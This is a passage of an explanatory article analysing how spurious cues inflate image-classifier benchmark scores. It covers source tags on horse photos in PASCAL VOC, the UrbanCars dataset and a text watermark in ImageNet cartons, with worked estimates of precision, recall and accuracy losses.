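| Tags erased, the two horses fall to ranks 13 and 17 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 17, 20 | 0.81 |
| Tags erased, the two horses fall to the bottom | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 18, 99, 100 | 0.72 |

With the tags in place, precision is 1 at the seven recall levels from 0 to 0.6, and then 0.875, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5. The average over the 11 levels is 9.925/11, or 0.90. If the tagged horses fall to the bottom of the list, precision is 1 only up to a recall of 0.4, and it is 0.1 at the last two levels, because finding all the horses means going through the whole list.

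The erasure loss in this list is therefore at most 18 points, and 9 points if the two horses fall only a few places. The loss is larger than you might expect from the last two recall levels alone, because losing two horses from the top also lowers precision further down, where the same number of other pictures is now mixed with fewer horses.

The same reasoning limits the AP possible on the real test set. If a fifth of the horses fell to the bottom of the ranking, precision at recall levels 0.9 and 1 would be close to 5.5%, the share of images in the whole set that contain horses. Even if the classifier ranked all the remaining horses perfectly, its AP would be only (9 × 1 + 2 × 0.055) / 11, or about 83%.

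The effect on the whole benchmark would be much smaller, because researchers usually compare classifiers by mean AP over the 20 classes. A loss of 18 points on horses would lower the Fisher-vector classifier's mean AP by 0.9 points, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

### What the comparison of recall can tell us

Lapuschkin and colleagues did compare recall on the tagged and untagged horses in the test set, which allows a different estimate. If s is the share of horse pictures with a tag, the tag raises the overall recall by about

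s × (recall on tagged horses − recall on untagged horses)

If recall were 95% on the tagged horses and 75% on the others (invented figures), the overall recall would be 79%, and the tag would account for 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. This assumes that the tagged horses would be as easy to recognise as the others if they had no tag, which seems reasonable because the fine-tuned network's recall was about the same for both groups.

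Recall is a better measure than AP for this comparison because AP depends on the size of the group. Suppose 55 tagged horses and 219 untagged horses are ranked separately against the same 4,678 pictures without horses, and 20 of those pictures rank above the middle horse of each group. Precision at that point is about 58% for the tagged group and 85% for the untagged one, although the classifier ranks both equally well. Comparing APs would therefore make the tag look less helpful than it is.

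The retraining loss is harder to estimate, because it requires training the Fisher-vector classifier again on the VOC 2007 pictures with the tags erased. The fine-tuned network has a similar AP on horses (81.60%, against 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier), but it is a different type of classifier, so its AP can't be used to estimate the loss. The retrained classifier's AP might not fall much, since many of the untagged pictures come from horse shows, where it could rely on hurdles instead, so a small loss would not mean that it had learned to recognise horses.

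### An artificial dataset where the cues are known

Li and colleagues' UrbanCars dataset shows how far these quantities can differ. Each picture combines a car, a city or country background, and a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background fits the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and so does the second object. Both fit in 90.25%, and neither fits in 0.25%.

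A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had an accuracy of 97.6% when the test gave each combination the same weight as in training. On pictures where neither cue fitted the car, its accuracy was 28.4%, which is 69.2 points lower and worse than guessing between two classes. Those pictures had so little weight in the main score that getting all of them wrong would have lowered it by only a quarter of a point.

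Li and colleagues then trained networks in ways meant to reduce their reliance on the cues. Two of the results are especially useful here:

| Network | Main accuracy (%) | Change, background doesn't fit | Change, second object doesn't fit | Change, neither fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Method given labels for both cues | 89.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
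| Li and colleagues' own method | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Results from the second network suggest that the cues carried 8.6 points of the original accuracy, but results from the third suggest less than one point. Part of the larger loss probably comes from the training method, not the missing cues. Because the loss after retraining depends on how the new classifier learns, a single figure for the horse tag would need a description of the training.

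UrbanCars is a much more extreme case than VOC, where far fewer pictures have the cue, but the cue can raise the test score on both datasets.

### The unmarked cartons in ImageNet

The ImageNet validation images of cartons have no watermark, so both the share and the erasure loss are zero for this class. Learning the watermark can't have raised accuracy on these images and may have lowered it.

Watermarks could plausibly limit what a network learns about cardboard, because the updates to the last layer shrink with the prediction error. A watermarked carton with a predicted probability of 0.95 has an error of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a carton with a predicted probability of 0.5. If half of the training cartons had the watermark, the network would have to learn what boxes look like mainly from the other half.

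The cue could also help slightly in other classes. If a missing watermark lowers the carton score, the network may misclassify fewer crates and packets as cartons. The net effect on the benchmark could therefore be even smaller than the effect on cartons.

ResNet-50 recognises 24 of the 50 pictures of cartons (48%), 14 fewer than the 38 it would recognise at its overall accuracy of 76%. To tell whether the watermark explains this shortfall, as Li and colleagues conclude, we would need to know how well the same network recognises cartons if it never learns the watermark.

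Some ImageNet classes are hard for reasons unrelated to marks. For example, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes, and no network can reliably tell them apart. Cartons are less ambiguous, but ResNet-50 mislabeled some as "printer" or "modem", which are products that come in boxes, often with a picture of the product on the side. If these photographs show such boxes, any network might get them wrong.

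Adding the watermark raises the accuracy on cartons to 88%. This shows that ResNet-50 responds to the text, but it doesn't prove that the missing watermark was the problem, because a strong cue would raise the accuracy on any difficult class. If all the training pictures of "sunglasses" had a red dot and those of "sunglass" didn't, adding the dot to the test pictures of "sunglasses" would improve the results a great deal. The gain also doesn't show how many cartons ResNet-50 would recognise if it had never learned the cue.

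Results on ImageNetV2 make it less likely that the 48% comes from an unlucky choice of pictures. With the added text, ResNet-50 recognised seven more of that set's ten carton images, so it recognised at most three without the text, although its overall accuracy on the set was 63%. However, ImageNetV2 was designed to resemble the original set, so a class that is difficult in one would probably be difficult in the other.

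One could test this directly by training the same network twice, once on the usual pictures and once with the watermarked cartons replaced by unmarked ones, and comparing the two on the 50 validation cartons. If the second network recognised about 38 of them, the watermark would explain the whole shortfall, whereas a score of 25 would mean that the class itself is hard.

The result would hardly affect the benchmark, because cartons account for only 0.1% of top-1 accuracy. Classifying fourteen more of the 50,000 pictures correctly would raise overall accuracy by 0.028 percentage points, and recognising all 50 cartons would raise it by 0.052.

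### Accuracy after suppressing the cue

Li and colleagues also measured overall accuracy after making networks less sensitive to the watermark. The table's first row shows the ResNet-50 whose last layer they retrained on pictures with added text. For the other rows, they also tried to reduce the network's reliance on texture and background. All the ViTs were pretrained with MAE except the last, which was pretrained on Instagram pictures.

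| Network | Top-1 accuracy, before and after (%) | IN-W Gap, before and after | Carton Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, watermark only | 76.39, 76.32 | −25.40, −5.78 | +30, +14 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39, 76.25 | −25.40, −6.18 | +30, +10 |
| Mid-sized ViT, MAE | 83.72, 83.68 | −4.60, −2.48 | +24, +6 |
| Large ViT, MAE | 85.95, 85.84 | −4.36, −1.74 | +22, +12 |
| Very large ViT, MAE | 86.89, 86.84 | −3.48, −1.11 | +30, +28 |
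| Mid-sized ViT, Instagram | 85.29, 85.37 | −5.43, −2.50 | +24, +8 |

None of the accuracies changed by more than 0.14 points, and one rose slightly. The 0.07-point drop in the first row is a net loss of 35 correct predictions out of 50,000. On watermarked copies of the same pictures, the same network's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 70.5%, a gain of about 9,800 correct predictions.

Benchmark accuracy therefore gives almost no information about how strongly a network relies on the watermark. Li and colleagues compared 14 versions of ResNet-50 that share their earlier layers and differ only in how the researchers retrained the last part. Thirteen have accuracies between 75.90% and 76.40%, but their IN-W Gaps range from −5.8 to −26.4 and their Carton Gaps from +10 to +38.

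These results don't show whether suppressing the cue helped with unmarked cartons, because the study doesn't report accuracy on them afterwards. The Carton Gap could have shrunk with or without much improvement on those images. If a network recognises 50% of cartons without the text and 80% with it, the gap is +30. A later gap of +14 could come from accuracies of 52% and 66%, meaning the network gained almost nothing on unmarked cartons and responded less to the text. It could also come from 66% and 80%, meaning the network became much better at recognising unmarked cartons. The two outcomes differ by seven unmarked cartons, or 0.014 percentage points of overall accuracy.

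The method also doesn't show what a network would learn if it were trained from the start on pictures without the watermark. The retraining changed only the last layer of each network, so the earlier layers kept what they had learned from the original pictures. If the watermark had kept those layers from learning more about boxes, the new last layer couldn't make up for it.

Bykov and colleagues similarly found, in an experiment with Caltech-256, that accuracy did not change significantly even when they left out the 10% of DenseNet-161's features (about 220) that responded most strongly to Chinese text. Because they retrained the last layer each time, the remaining features could take over from the missing ones. The result is closer to a retraining loss than to an erasure loss, and it doesn't show that the original classifier made no use of the missing features.

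### What happens when more pictures have the mark

Overall accuracy on ImageNet says little about photographs from places where watermarks are common, but we can estimate how it would change with the share of marked pictures. If a share q has a watermark like the one in ImageNet-W, and the marks appear equally often in all classes, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = accuracy on ordinary pictures + q × IN-W Gap

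The table compares the ResNet-50 from the first row above before and after the researchers targeted the watermark:

| Share of pictures with the watermark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.39 | 76.32 |
| 1% | 76.14 | 76.26 |
| 10% | 73.85 | 75.74 |
| 100% | 50.99 | 70.54 |

The two versions are equally accurate when q is 0.07 / (25.40 − 5.78), or about 0.36%. So the version with the slightly lower benchmark score is the better choice when more than one picture in 280 has such a watermark. A wholesaler's catalogue could easily exceed that share, while someone's holiday photographs probably wouldn't.

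These figures are for dense Chinese text. Many watermarks on the web are probably in Latin letters, which affect ResNet-50 far less. Based on its result for the English word, Latin text on a tenth of the pictures would lower its accuracy by about 0.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the Chinese text.
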